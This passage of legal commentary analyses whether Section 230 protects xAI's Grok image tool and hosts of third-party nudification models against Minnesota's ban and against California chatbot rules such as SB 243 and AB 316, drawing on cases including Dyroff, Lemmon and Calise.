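Minnesota's brief partly supports xAI on the first point. To show that xAI is not speaking, the state argues that Grok's image tool only facilitates "content generation by users", and quotes xAI's complaint, which refers to images "that users create". The state also cites *Dyroff*, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on recommendations. But xAI would probably still be a co-provider of the images, as in the example of the dentist's edited photograph, and the defense would then fail.

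Even if a court treated the images as third-party content, xAI would still have to address the second point. The state contends that its law regulates a tool's features, like the speed filter that the parents challenged in *Lemmon*. xAI could comply by removing the feature, without reviewing any images after they are created. xAI would answer that the law forbids only certain images, so in practice it must screen users' requests and the images they receive. Under *Calise*, the result could depend on whether removing the feature is a realistic alternative to monitoring.

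Under the same assumption, the duty in California's SB 243 to disclose that a chatbot is AI would probably survive, because the operator would be making its own statement. The duty to keep the chatbot from producing certain content would look like a duty to moderate, so Section 230(e)(3) could block suits over it. AB 316 would remain in force but matter less, because Section 230 would defeat many claims before a defendant could try to blame the software.

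Section 230 is more likely to block Minnesota's law when a company only hosts other people's software. The ban covers downloads, so it may apply to a site that offers thousands of other people's models, a few of which can nudify photographs. Such a site could argue that each model is information from another provider and that finding and removing the banned ones is ordinary moderation. That argument would not require a court to treat AI output as third-party content. It would be weaker if the site had recruited the makers of those models, as EZ Lynk allegedly recruited the makers of delete tunes. The legislature could avoid most of the problem by limiting the ban to companies that run the software themselves, but people could then download a nudification model and use it on their own computers.
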